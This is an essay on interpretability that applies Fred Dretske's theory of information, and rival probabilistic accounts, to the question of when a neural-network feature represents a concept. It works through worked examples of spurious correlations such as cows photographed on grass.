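# When does an internal representation carry information about a concept? Dretske's account and spurious sources in learned features

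## What does it mean to say that an activation carries information about a concept?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by computing many intermediate numbers. It consists of layers of simple units, or neurons. A unit's activation is the value it takes on a particular input, and the word also refers to the list of values that a whole group of units takes. A training procedure adjusts the connections between units until the outputs are right. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how a network learns but not what it learns. Nobody chooses what the intermediate numbers stand for, and interpretability is the attempt to find out.

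Researchers often claim that a neuron represents cows or that a direction represents truth. Their evidence is usually that the activation is high on examples with the concept and low on the rest. This can be good evidence, but it can also be nearly worthless, because the activation may follow something else that happened to accompany the concept in those examples. Philosophers worked on a closely related problem long before large networks existed. Fred Dretske, an American philosopher of mind, tried to explain what mental states are about in terms of the information they carry, and his standard for carrying information was far stricter than a correlation on a dataset.

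### Features, concepts and probes

A concept is a property of the input or of the world, such as containing a cow or being true. To study one, a researcher needs labels. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines the activation f(x) and the concept label c(x) as functions of an input x. The label may come from human annotators, who mark each example 1 or 0, or from a second network that estimates the probability that the concept is present. Researchers therefore always compare an activation with a label, whose accuracy depends on its source. Barez and colleagues also allow for concepts that a network treats as units but that people have no word for. Methods that start from labels miss these concepts because nobody can label them.

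A feature is a neuron, or a direction in activation space, proposed as a carrier of information about something. Researchers began using directions because single neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human observer. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example in which the vector for "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3], the vector for "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], and the vector for the sentence "dogs jump" is their sum, [2.6, 1.5]. To measure how much "dogs" there is in an activation vector, one multiplies it entry by entry with the "dogs" vector and adds the products. "Dogs" alone gives 4.09, "dogs jump" gives 4.75, and "jump" alone gives 0.66. The last figure would be zero if the direction responded only to "dogs", but the two vectors are not quite at right angles, so the presence of "jump" slightly raises the reading for "dogs".

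Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition of "feature", which requires a feature's activation to predict the concept and to causally affect behaviour connected with it. A researcher who has only a correlation has not yet shown the causal effect, so it seems safer to treat features as candidates.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a concept's label from a network's activations. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) explains that probes should be small because restricting them to simple functions, typically linear ones, rules out trivial successes. A linear probe also yields a direction in activation space. *Probing the Probes* (2025) mentions, among other methods, finding a direction by subtracting the mean activation over examples without the concept from the mean over examples with it.

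According to *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations*, a common practical criterion is that a neuron represents a concept if its activation can classify that concept. The remaining problems arise because this is usually tested on a sample from the training distribution, which is the population of inputs, with their relative frequencies, that the training examples came from.

### Vehicle and content

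The word "feature" has a second ambiguity, because it can mean something inside the network or something in the input. Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, collected passages from two influential interpretability papers that use the word both ways. Olah and colleagues (2020) wrote that weights connect features to one another, which puts features inside the network, but elsewhere in the same paper features are things that a neuron detects, such as the eyes and whiskers of a cat. Elhage and colleagues (2022) mostly used the word for properties of the input, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, but sometimes for directions in activation space.

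Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal thing that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. On a map, the lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. If "feature" stands for the vehicle and "concept" for a possible content, researchers can ask where in the network a feature is, in a single neuron or in a direction across many, and separately ask what it represents. A researcher can locate a feature precisely and still be wrong about what it represents.

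*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes the second question as the search for a theory of content, which would explain what makes a representation about cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. The paper also points out that machine learning researchers sometimes use "representation" loosely to mean any intermediate pattern of activation. In the narrower philosophical sense, a representation is a component whose function is to encode information about something outside the system and thereby drive appropriate behaviour. Many activation patterns are representations in the loose sense, but showing that one is a representation in the narrow sense requires an argument.

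### Measuring the information

Information theory supplies a standard measure of how closely two variables go together. It starts from uncertainty. If C is the concept label, its entropy is

H(C) = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c),

where the sum runs over the possible values of C. When cows and camels are equally frequent, the entropy of the label "cow or camel" is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin. The mutual information between the label and a unit's activation U is

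I(C;U) = H(C) − H(C|U),

where H(C|U) is the uncertainty about C that remains, on average, once one knows U. Mutual information is zero exactly when the two variables are statistically independent, and with two equally frequent animals it cannot exceed 1 bit. Barez and colleagues report that interpretability researchers often use it to estimate how strongly a representation encodes a property. They add that such measures do not directly establish causal mechanisms.

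*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a thought experiment about classifying cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. A network trained on them can get its training examples right by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, but it then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach. Real networks behave this way too. The textbook chapter *Generalization, geometry, and causality* reproduces pictures of cows on unusual backgrounds with the labels an image classifier gave them.

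Suppose we give a classifier pictures of 500 cows and 500 camels, each standing on grass or sand. The classifier has a grass unit, which fires exactly when the picture contains grass, and a cow-shape unit, which fires exactly when the picture contains the shape of a cow. We can compare three datasets that differ only in how many of each animal stand on each background.

| Dataset | Animals on grass | P(cow, given that the grass unit fires) | Grass unit's information about "cow" | Cow-shape unit's information about "cow" |
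|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 500 cows, no camels | 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Second | 475 cows, 25 camels | 0.95 | about 0.71 bits | 1 bit |
| Third | 250 cows, 250 camels | 0.5 | 0 bits | 1 bit |

In the middle row, the uncertainty about the animal is 1 bit before anyone looks at the grass unit. If the unit fires, the odds are 95 to 5 for a cow, and if it doesn't fire, they are 95 to 5 for a camel. Either way, the remaining entropy is about 0.29 bits, so observing the unit reduces the uncertainty by about 0.71 bits.

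The grass unit has the same connections and responds to the same thing in every row, but its information about cows goes from the maximum to nothing. The amount also depends on how common cows are. Suppose 95% of cows and 5% of camels are on grass, as in the second dataset, but there are 100 cows and 1,900 camels. Then 95 cows and 95 camels stand on grass, so the probability of a cow given that the unit fires drops to 0.5, and the mutual information drops to about 0.17 bits. The amount of information the unit carries about cows is therefore defined only for a given distribution.

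Mutual information measures how strongly an activation and a label depend on each other, but not which value of one goes with which value of the other. A unit that fires for every camel and no cow has 1 bit of mutual information with the label "cow" on all three datasets, the same as the cow-shape unit.

### Two units that no statistic can separate

On the first dataset, the grass unit and the cow-shape unit have the same value on each of the 1,000 photographs. Any quantity computed only from pairs of activation and label, such as accuracy, correlation or mutual information, must therefore be the same for both units.

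Like the units, the labels don't separate cows from grass on the first dataset, because the column "contains a cow" is identical to the column "contains grass". A researcher looking for a grass detector would have found the cow-shape unit, with a perfect score.

Collecting more photographs does not help if they come from the same distribution. Neither does the usual precaution of testing on unseen examples. Arjovsky and colleagues note that researchers commonly shuffle training and test examples together. The test set then contains the same correlations as the training set.

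A photograph on which the two units differ does help. The second dataset has fifty, 25 of cows on sand and 25 of camels on grass. Researchers disagree somewhat about how much one can conclude from such exceptions. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine two sets of photographs from different countries, with 80% of the cows on pasture in one and 90% in the other, and they want a learning method to discard the grass because its link with cows varies between the sets. (If each set has as many camels as cows, and the camels stand on sand at the same rates, the grass unit carries about 0.28 bits about "cow" in the first country and 0.53 in the second.) *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) argues that the first set is enough, because only 80% of its cows are on grass, so grass cannot be what "cow" means. The paper acknowledges that this standard is much stricter, and risky. If some pictures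 labelled "cow" contain no cow, a learner that applied it might discard the features of cows too.

Both proposals require exceptions in the data. The first dataset has none, and real datasets can have almost none for a confound that nobody has thought of.

### Three levels of representation

The two units are indistinguishable on the data, and whether that matters depends on what one means by "represents". *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sorts the existing uses of the word into three levels.

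At Level 1, a representation is any internal state that carries information about something. By this definition, a person's heart rate represents their level of excitement, and any non-constant function of the data represents the data. Much of machine learning uses the word this way, which lets researchers study the mathematics of hidden layers without first settling what "really" counts as representing. But this definition gives no reason to prefer a late layer of a network to the raw image. Processing can't add information, so the pixels carry at least as much information about cows as any unit the network computes from them.

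At Level 2, a state counts if its information is usable, meaning that it is relevant to the system's goals or is in a format the rest of the system could read, and preferably both. The signals leaving the retina contain information about which object a person is looking at, but extracting it takes a great deal of further processing. A linear probe is a typical Level 2 tool because it assumes both a task and a simple reader.

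At Level 3, a state must actually be used, meaning that it has a causal effect on behaviour or on other parts of the system. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone judging the overall direction of a field of moving dots. Many states of the person's nervous system carry information about the direction of individual dots or clusters, but perhaps only some of these states contribute to the judgement. At Level 3, only the states that contribute represent the direction of motion.

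Baker and colleagues insist that each level suits its own kind of research and that the levels are not a ranking. But researchers may have one notion in mind and evidence for another. At a conference in 2024, the group asked visitors to their poster which level they use when thinking about representations and which they use when publishing. Some thought at a higher level than they published at, and none did the reverse. The poll was informal and its respondents were self-selected, so it is weak evidence.

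Moving up the levels does not by itself distinguish the two units. On the first dataset, the grass unit carries 1 bit about cows, and that information is useful for the task and could hardly be in a simpler format. In the network that Arjovsky and colleagues imagine, the classifier's answer depends on the greenery, so the network also uses the information. Switching the unit off would change the answers, which would show that the unit affects them but not whether it is about cows or about grass. The frog is the standard example of this problem. Neuroscientists have known for decades that a part of the frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and triggers the snap at prey, but Baker and colleagues report that there is still debate over whether its content is "frog food" or "small moving objects".

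As those who proposed it acknowledge, Level 1 does not in general settle which of many correlates is the content. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a bit of texture, and at Level 1 it plausibly represents all of these at once. Level 1 also cannot account for misrepresentation. Someone who puts on glasses that flip the visual scene will reach to the wrong side of a cup, and it is natural to say that their visual system misrepresents where the cup is, yet the statistical dependence between scene and brain state is as strong as before. The camel unit that scores a full bit about "cow" shows the same problem. When the grass unit fires at an empty meadow, its firing is an error if it represents cows but correct if it represents grass, and Level 1 gives no basis for choosing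 between these interpretations.

Baker and colleagues put one restriction on Level 1. An internal state represents something only if it depends on that thing statistically, and the dependence "must not be spurious". They do not define "spurious" there, and whether the grass unit represents cows depends on the definition. A statistician might call a dependence spurious if it is an accident of the sample and would disappear with more data. The grass unit's dependence on cows is not spurious in this sense, since cows do live on grass and more photographs from the same pastures would keep showing it. Arjovsky and colleagues instead call a correlation spurious if one does not expect it to hold in the future in the same way as in the past. By that definition the dependence is spurious, because it would not hold in photographs of cows on a beach.

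*Generalization, geometry, and causality* offers a causal reading on which it also fails, but for a different reason. According to the chapter, the pasture may well be a cause of the cow's being there, because cows graze in pastures. But if the farmer leads the cow back to the stable, the grass stays in the picture and the cow is gone. On this reading, a dependence can be spurious even if it has a good explanation and holds in every photograph anyone has taken.

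## What did Dretske require before a signal carries information?

Dretske developed his account in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) and summarised it in the *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983). He wanted to explain minds in terms of information, so he could not define information as something that minds read into events. Tracks in the snow carry information about the animals in the woods whether or not anybody sees them. He required the signal to depend on its source without exception and as a matter of law, meaning roughly that the signal would not have occurred without the condition it carries information about. At their Level 1, Baker and colleagues require only a statistical dependence that is not spurious.

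### From averages to single signals

Dretske starts from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, the source of entropy and mutual information. In this theory, a throw of a fair die generates log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, because it has six equally likely outcomes. The theory describes a channel by averaging over all the signals it can transmit, which is what an engineer needs to design a code. Dretske wanted an account of the content of a particular signal, and contents can't be averaged. If a man hears that his grandmother has had a stroke and that his daughter is getting married, we can average the amounts of information in the two messages, but we can't use that average to work out what he heard.

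In *The Informational Turn in Philosophy*, Adams gives an example in which the amount of information is the same at the source and the receiver but the content differs. A company chooses Susan from eight equally likely candidates, which generates 3 bits. A clerk then enters a name on the employment form. Entering "Susan" generates 3 bits at the receiving end, but so would entering "Tony" by mistake, since that is also one name out of eight. If the clerk enters "Tony", all 3 bits are noise because they do not depend on whom the company chose.

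Unlike mutual information, single firings also distinguish the camel unit from the cow-shape unit, because a cow is present when the cow-shape unit fires and absent when the camel unit fires.

### The definition

On Dretske's definition, a signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1.

Here, s is the source, F is a condition the source may be in, and k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities at the source. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if the needle's position leaves no chance that the tank is empty. The second half of the definition excludes anything that was certain beforehand. If the driver already knows that there is petrol in the tank, the gauge does not give her that information.

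The probability belongs to a kind of signal, such as the needle pointing to "half full", and not to each occurrence of it. In the second dataset, 475 cows and 25 camels stand on grass, so when the grass unit fires, the animal could be a camel. On Dretske's definition, the unit therefore never carries the information that there is a cow, even when the picture shows one.

According to Scarantino's *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, Dretske suggested that a signal that leaves one state of the source much more likely than the others carries the information that the source is *probably* in that state. By that rule, the grass unit carries the information that the picture probably contains a cow. This is different from the information that the picture does contain a cow, and it would also be true of a picture of a camel.

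### Three arguments for a probability of 1

It would be natural to set the threshold at, say, 0.9, and Dretske gives three arguments against doing so.

One of Dretske's arguments against a probability threshold below 1 concerns conjunctions. Suppose the threshold is 0.9, and a signal makes it 0.91 probable that the animal in a picture is a cow and 0.91 probable that it is brown. The signal then carries both pieces of information. But if the two properties are independent given the signal, the probability of a brown cow is 0.91 × 0.91, or about 0.83, so the signal does not carry the information that the animal is a brown cow. Dretske finds this unacceptable. Raising the threshold doesn't help unless it reaches 1. For any threshold t below 1, two independent contents with the same probability between t and √t will each pass while their conjunction fails.

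Another argument rests on Dretske's xerox principle, named after the photocopier, which says that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. A sound reaching someone's ear carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that somebody is pressing the button, so the sound carries that information too. Without this principle, information could not travel along a chain. The principle fails if a conditional probability of 0.91 is enough for each link to carry information. If an error at either link breaks the chain, the probability falls to 0.83 over two links, and over eight it falls to about 0.47. Dretske describes the result as a chain in which every link passes the information on but the information does not reach the end.

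Labels make such chains common in interpretability. A unit's firing may make it 0.91 probable that an annotator marked the picture as containing a cow, and the mark may make it 0.91 probable that there is a cow. If the errors are independent, and 9% of the unmarked pictures contain a cow as well, the firing makes a cow only 0.84 probable. (The figure is slightly above 0.83 because two errors can cancel.)

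The remaining argument is based on knowledge, which Dretske defines as belief caused by information. If somebody draws a ball at random from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, we can't know that it is red just from knowing what was in the bag, so there seems to be no reason to say that we have the information that it is red. Likewise, in a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999999 probability of losing, but nobody holding a ticket knows before the draw that it will lose. Any probability threshold below 1 would also be arbitrary.

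This argument matters only to someone who wants information to yield knowledge. A researcher who just wants a good predictor of cows can accept a probability below 1, as someone betting on a red ball would. The conjunction argument and the xerox principle don't depend on knowledge, and they seem harder to set aside because researchers routinely combine findings about separate properties and trace a property from one layer to the next.

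### Truth and nested information

Dretske requires the probability that s is F to be 1 whenever the signal occurs, so information in his sense cannot be false. He compares misinformation to a decoy duck, which is not a kind of duck. People also use the word "information" more loosely, and *Information without truth* distinguishes natural information, which Dretske's definition covers, from non-natural information. Spots carry natural information about measles because of a reliable physical correlation, while three rings on the bell of a bus carry non-natural information that the bus is full because of a convention. Non-natural information can be false, since a driver can ring three times on an empty bus.

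Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, call this tie to truth one of two deep problems for Dretske's approach, because a representation has to be capable of error. The objection isn't decisive, because Dretske distinguished representing from carrying information. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that, on his account, a state represents what it carried information about while the subject was learning, so it can be wrong later.

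A signal also carries many pieces of information at once. Whatever carries the information that something is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle, that it is not a circle, and that it is a circle or a square. Dretske calls such information nested and contrasts it with linguistic meaning. If Herman says that he won't come to a party, his words mean only that he won't come, but his saying them may carry the information that he dislikes the host, or that he speaks English. Similarly, a unit whose firing carries the information that there is a cow also carries the information that there is a mammal, an animal, and something that is not a camel. So we may be correct in saying that a unit "carries information about animals" and still not know what the unit is for.

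### Background knowledge

Dretske uses a chess game to explain k, what the receiver already knows about the possibilities at the source. A player receives the message that her opponent's knight is not on a certain square. If she already knows that the opponent's other pieces occupy all but one of the other squares the knight could have reached, the message carries the information that the knight is on the remaining square. For a spectator who has not seen the board, the same message carries only the information that the knight is not on the first square.

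This makes information relative to a receiver but not necessarily subjective, since there is a fact about what the message excludes for someone with given knowledge. The definition looks circular, however, because Dretske's theory also explains knowledge in terms of information. Dretske answers that one can apply the definition repeatedly. The player learned where the other pieces stand from earlier signals, and one can trace these back to signals that presupposed no knowledge of the source. Scarantino remarks that, as far as he knows, nobody has worked out the details.

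### Coincidence and law

The probabilities in Dretske's account are not observed frequencies, although we have so far treated them as if they were. If they were, the grass unit would meet his standard on the first dataset, where 500 cows and no camels stand on grass.

In one of Dretske's examples, Ann calls Bob exactly when Carl calls Dora, purely by coincidence, and nobody else calls Bob or Dora. In the record of calls, Ann is dialling Bob every time Dora's phone rings. Dretske holds that the ringing of Dora's phone still carries no information about Ann. Because the correlation is accidental, he says, it does not affect the probability that Ann is dialling, given that Dora's phone is ringing. This claim only makes sense if the probability reflects how the two events depend on each other, and it would be false if the probability were just the observed frequency.

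Dretske tests whether a signal depends on a condition by asking whether the signal would have occurred without it. Suppose two rooms are both at 72°F and a thermometer in one of them reads 72. The thermometer carries information about its own room because it would not have read 72 unless that room had been at 72. It carries none about the other room, since it would still have read 72 if the other room had been freezing. A record of readings and temperatures cannot show this difference as long as the two rooms happen to be at the same temperature.

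Dretske's closest example to the cows on grass is about spheres. Suppose that all the spheres a person ever meets happen to be plastic, though no law makes them so. A state of the person's brain may then carry the information that a thing is spherical without carrying the information that it is plastic. Likewise, if only cows stand on grass in the first dataset because of an accident in how someone assembled it, the grass unit's firing carries the information that there is grass but not that there is a cow. The reverse is true of the cow-shape unit, even though the two units have identical activations on all 1,000 pictures.

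The requirement allows some confounds. Dretske accepts that if two properties are lawfully related in the right way, no signal can carry information about one without carrying information about the other. If the world were such that only cows could stand on grass, the grass unit's firing would carry the information that there is a cow, by the xerox principle. The actual correlation between cows and grass is neither a coincidence nor a law, since cows graze on grass but nothing prevents a camel from standing on it.

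The weight of this reason depends on how strictly one understands "lawful", and Scarantino shows that Dretske changed his mind about this. In another formulation in his 1981 book, Dretske required that s be F, given the signal, by virtue of a law of nature or logic. By 1988 he required only some condition, lawful or otherwise, that explains why the correlation persists. Grazing might well satisfy this weaker requirement, in which case the grass unit would fail only because the correlation is not perfect.

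Background knowledge may also let a signal carry information because of a coincidence. A researcher who knows that every animal on grass in the first dataset is a cow can conclude from the unit's firing that the picture contains a cow, much as the chess player can locate the knight. If we include that fact in k, the definition seems to imply that the firing carries the information that there is a cow. Scarantino accepts this kind of result, using the philosopher Nelson Goodman's example of coins in his pocket that all happen to be silver. For someone who knows this, learning that a coin is in Goodman's pocket carries the information that it is silver. Dretske resisted this conclusion in the telephone case. He granted that someone who knew of the coincidence could predict one call from the other, but insisted that the calls would still be independent.

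Perhaps one can reconcile these verdicts by noting who supplies what. The unit supplies the fact that there is grass, and the researcher supplies the connection between grass and cows. It would be a mistake to credit the unit with both. (Training may have built the same connection into later layers of the network, but that is a fact about those layers and not about the unit.)

### The charge that almost nothing qualifies

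The most common objection to Dretske is that hardly any real signal raises a probability to 1. Stegmann's *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information* lists many philosophers who have made it. Scarantino calls it the Stringency Problem and gives six examples of signals that scientists describe as informative but that don't meet Dretske's standard. They include vervet monkeys' alarm calls for eagles, a frown as a sign of anger, deer tracks in the snow, and the bell that precedes an electric shock in experiments on rats. The problem gets worse if we read Dretske as also requiring a law, because no law of nature connects frowns with anger.

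Dretske anticipated this objection. He replied that we always calculate such probabilities while holding some stable circumstances fixed, which he called channel conditions, so the mere possibility that a voltmeter has a broken spring does not stop its readings from carrying information. Scarantino doubts that this is enough. He is willing to assume that a doorbell's wires are intact, but children sometimes ring and run away, and that possibility is too realistic to ignore. The ringing therefore leaves some chance that there is no visitor at the door.

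The grass unit on the second dataset resembles this doorbell, with 25 camels in place of the children. Almost any unit in a trained network would resemble it too. Taken literally, Dretske's standard implies that practically no activation carries the information that a concept is present, even in many units that researchers have good reason to call detectors.

### Accounts on which a signal only has to change a probability

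Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, a study of how signalling evolves, measures the information in a signal by the extent to which it changes probabilities. A signal's content is then a list with one entry for each possible state of the source, and each entry is

log₂ [P(state | signal) / P(state)].

In the second dataset, half of the animals are cows, and the firing of the grass unit raises the probability of a cow from 0.5 to 0.95 and lowers that of a camel from 0.5 to 0.05. The list is then about 0.93 bits for "cow" and −3.32 bits for "camel". Weighting these entries by 0.95 and 0.05 and adding them gives the 0.71 bits of mutual information that the unit has on this dataset. The unit's silence gives the same figure by symmetry. A signal that meets Dretske's standard is the extreme case, in which every state but one gets an entry of minus infinity because the signal rules it out.

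Scarantino agrees that changing a probability is enough, but he objects that Skyrms's list leaves out how probable each state ends up. Suppose again that there are 100 cows and 1,900 camels, with 95 of each on grass. When the unit fires, the probability of a cow rises from 0.05 to 0.5, so the firing adds 3.32 bits in favour of "cow". On the third dataset, the probability of a cow when the unit fires is also 0.5, but it was 0.5 already, so the firing adds nothing. Scarantino therefore includes both the change in probability and the resulting probability in the content of a signal, and he makes both relative to the receiver's background data.

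Scarantino's account covers all six of his examples, since the alarm call does make an eagle more probable. It also doesn't require lawfulness. He admits that accidental correlations are unreliable, because one can't expect them to continue, and a copper coin would not have been silver if Goodman had put it in his pocket. But he thinks this affects whether a signal transmits information reliably, not whether it transmits any.

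### The weaker accounts against Dretske's three arguments

If a signal only had to raise a condition's probability to carry information about it, a signal could carry information about each of two conditions while making it impossible that both hold. For example, a signal that a die shows 1 or 2 raises the probability of "1 or 3" from 1/3 to 1/2, and does the same for "2 or 3". Both are true only if the die shows 3, which the signal rules out.

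Chains fail in the same way. On a die roll, "1 or 2" raises the probability of "2 or 3" from 1/3 to 1/2, and "2 or 3" raises the probability of "3 or 4" from 1/3 to 1/2. But if the die shows 1 or 2, it cannot show 3 or 4. So if a signal only has to raise a probability, a chain can end in evidence against its last link, whereas with a threshold of 0.9 the information only gets weaker along the chain. A researcher who finds that a unit raises the probability of some texture, and that the texture raises the probability of a cow, can't conclude anything about the unit and cows without measuring that relation directly.

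Scarantino openly gives up Dretske's requirement that information be able to yield knowledge. On his account, a signal can carry positive information about a condition whose probability is 0.02 when the signal is present and 0.01 when it is absent, even though nobody could know on that basis that the condition holds. He argues that no theory can do everything Dretske wanted, because animals in natural environments mostly have to rely on information that does not yield knowledge.

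The link to truth also changes. When a monkey gives the eagle alarm call and there is no eagle, the call still carries positive information about an eagle. Scarantino does not regard this as false information, because it is still true that an eagle has become more probable. Skyrms and Barrett (2019) hold in *Propositional content in signals* that falsehood requires a notion of content beyond information. Females of one firefly genus imitate the mating flash of another and eat the males that approach. The information in the flash includes everything that correlates with it, both receptive females and hungry predators, so it is not false when the sender is a predator. Skyrms and Barrett can call the flash deceptive because they take its meaning from the contexts in which sender and receiver have common interests.

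A defender of the weaker accounts can say that the results about the die are harmless. If a signal's content is a list of probabilities, one can add an entry for the conjunction, or for the far end of a chain, and no paradox remains. The trouble arises only if one asks, yes or no, whether the signal carries the information that something is so. This seems right, but it limits the use of such accounts in interpretability, where claims are usually yes-or-no. "This neuron represents cows" is such a claim, and the weaker accounts do not justify inferring it from a list of probabilities.

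They also make it very easy for a signal to carry information. Artiga and Sebastián point out that activity in the photoreceptors of the eye raises the probability that light is striking the retina, but also that it is sunny, that the person is awake and that the shops are open. Rathkopf, in *What kind of information is brain information?*, makes a similar complaint about treating any correlation with a neuron as information. The brain is so densely connected that almost everything in it correlates with almost everything else, so carrying information would be trivial for a neuron. Artificial networks are also densely connected, and the complaint seems to apply equally to them.

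Stegmann describes two accounts that relax the demand for certainty but still require a reason for the correlation. Ruth Millikan requires a sign to correlate with what it signifies for a reason that explains why the correlation lasts or extends from place to place. Nicholas Shea requires the sign to make the condition it signifies more probable, and to do so for a common natural reason within some region of space and time. Both accounts exclude Ann's telephone calls and the accidentally plastic spheres, and both allow for alarm calls that are sometimes wrong. Even Scarantino concedes that an account of representation, as opposed to information, may need a requirement of this sort.

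These accounts do not exclude the grass unit, however. In photographs from ordinary farms, its firing makes a cow more probable, and there is a natural reason for this. On Shea's account, it therefore carries information about cows within the region where cows graze and camels are rare. Stegmann uses footprints to show how much depends on the region. In a forest with quails, prints of a certain shape might raise the probability of quails by 94%. If the forest also had many pheasants that left identical prints, the increase might be only 54%.

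## Can the training distribution count as a fixed background condition?

How strongly a footprint indicates quails depends on which forest one considers. Dretske's stricter account faces a similar difficulty, because a signal gives a condition a probability of 1 only as long as certain other things stay fixed. If a researcher may treat the backgrounds of the training photographs as fixed, the grass unit in the first dataset carries the information that there is a cow.

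### Channel conditions and relevant alternatives

A voltmeter's spring could break, the resistance of its leads could change, or a prankster could interfere with it. If all such possibilities counted, no pointer would ever carry information about anything. Dretske compares counting them all to refusing to call a refrigerator empty because there are still molecules in it.

Dretske therefore treats the failure of a channel condition, such as a broken spring, as an irrelevant alternative and sets its probability at 0. A relevant alternative is a possibility that the signal has to exclude before it carries the information.

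An alternative can be rare and still be relevant. In Dretske's example, somebody sees Jimmy come home early in the afternoon, when his twin brother, Johnny, rarely does. As long as it could have been Johnny, the sight does not carry the information that it is Jimmy, however unlikely that was. The example is consistent with voltmeter springs breaking more often than Johnny comes home early, so frequency alone can't distinguish the two cases.

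Dretske admits that there is "a certain arbitrary or pragmatic element" in deciding what is stable enough to be a channel condition. He doesn't consider this an objection, because he finds the same element in our ordinary concept of knowledge. But he doesn't think a possibility's relevance depends on what people are talking about. Jäger (2004), in *Skepticism, Information, and Closure*, reports Dretske's complaint against theories on which a person can lose knowledge just because someone mentions a possibility the person can't exclude. By the same reasoning, a critic who wants to show that the grass unit lacks information can't just imagine a camel on grass, but has to show that one could occur in the unit's circumstances.

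In a trained network, the connections between units correspond to the voltmeter's spring, but they are more stable because they do not change after training. The link between grass and cows is outside the network, but that alone does not disqualify it as a channel condition. As Scarantino notes, Dretske's channel conditions for a doorbell included intact wires and the absence of a demon who presses the button, which are also outside the listener.

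### The two units on the three datasets

"Cows stand on grass" can mean that every animal on grass is a cow or that every cow is on grass. For the grass unit's firing to carry the information that there is a cow, only the first has to be true, and it fails if a camel on grass is a relevant alternative. People more often mention a cow on a beach. If that is a relevant alternative, the unit's not firing doesn't carry the information that there is no cow.

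Dretske did not discuss such units, but we can apply his definition to them. The table shows whether, under it, each unit's firing carries the information that there is a cow.

| Dataset | Grass unit, holding the dataset's backgrounds fixed | Grass unit, if a camel on grass is a relevant alternative | Cow-shape unit, on either choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second | No, since 25 camels are on grass | No | Yes |
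| Third | No, since 250 camels are on grass | No | Yes |

The choice of channel conditions matters only for the first dataset, since we can't hold a condition fixed if the data already violate it. Even there, a very small change in the data can reverse the result. If we move one of the 500 camels from sand to grass, the grass unit no longer meets Dretske's standard, even with the backgrounds fixed, although its mutual information with the label "cow" falls only from 1 bit to about 0.99. This agrees with what Dretske says about the twins, but it means that a single photograph, perhaps a mislabeled one, can determine whether a unit carries the information, even in a large dataset.

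The cow-shape unit also depends on a channel condition, because it would fire at a plywood cow. Alvin Goldman describes a similar case in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*. Henry sees a barn from the road, and most of us would say he knows it is a barn. We then learn that the district is full of papier-mâché facsimiles that look exactly like barns from the road, and we become reluctant to say so, although nothing about Henry or his barn has changed. The cow-shape unit would be in Henry's position in a district with plywood cows along the roads. The units therefore differ in how stable their conditions are, since it is easier for a camel to get onto grass than for someone to build a plywood cow.

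We can apply an objection of Jäger's to the cow-shape unit. Suppose the unit's firing makes it certain that the thing in the picture is a cow. Then it is also certain that the thing is not a plywood cow, since nothing is both. If this was not certain beforehand, the firing meets both halves of Dretske's definition and carries the information that the thing is not a plywood cow, even though the unit would respond to a plywood cow in the same way. Jäger's own examples include a zebra and a cleverly painted mule, and he concludes that we must either give up Dretske's theory of information or accept scepticism.

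A defender of Dretske can reply that holding the absence of plywood cows fixed makes it certain before the unit fires, so the firing carries no information about it. Jäger would not accept this, because Dretske concedes that sceptical possibilities have some probability. I think the reply works if the channel conditions are held fixed for both probabilities in Dretske's definition, the one given the signal and the one without it. But then no signal carries information about its own channel conditions. The grass unit can't indicate whether the animals on grass are still all cows, and neither can a perfect score on photographs that share this condition.

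### Accidents, local mechanisms and laws

Whether a correlation is stable enough to hold fixed depends on what produces it. Some correlations are accidents of sampling. In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) give the example of a correlation between the moon's phase and air quality that appears in one sample and disappears in another. Dretske's account excludes such correlations, like the coincidental telephone calls, under any choice of channel conditions.

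A perfect correlation in a large dataset is rarely an accident of this kind. Suppose that each animal is equally likely to stand on grass or on sand. The chance that even 20 photographs show every cow on grass and every camel on sand is then about one in a million. (Someone who compares the labels with a million unrelated properties should still expect about one such match, so small samples remain risky.)

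Other correlations persist because of a local mechanism. Photographs of cows tend to show grass because farmers keep cows on pasture and photographers take their pictures there. Bell and Wang describe a network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. It learned to recognise a metal token that technicians place on the patient. Technicians at different hospitals place the token slightly differently, so it helped to predict the disease. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, discusses a Covid detector trained on negative X-rays from one collection and positive ones from another. The collections differed in how much space they showed above the patients' shoulders, and the model used this difference. These correlations are not coincidences, since more X-rays from the same sources would show them too. But a hospital could end one by giving its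 technicians new instructions.

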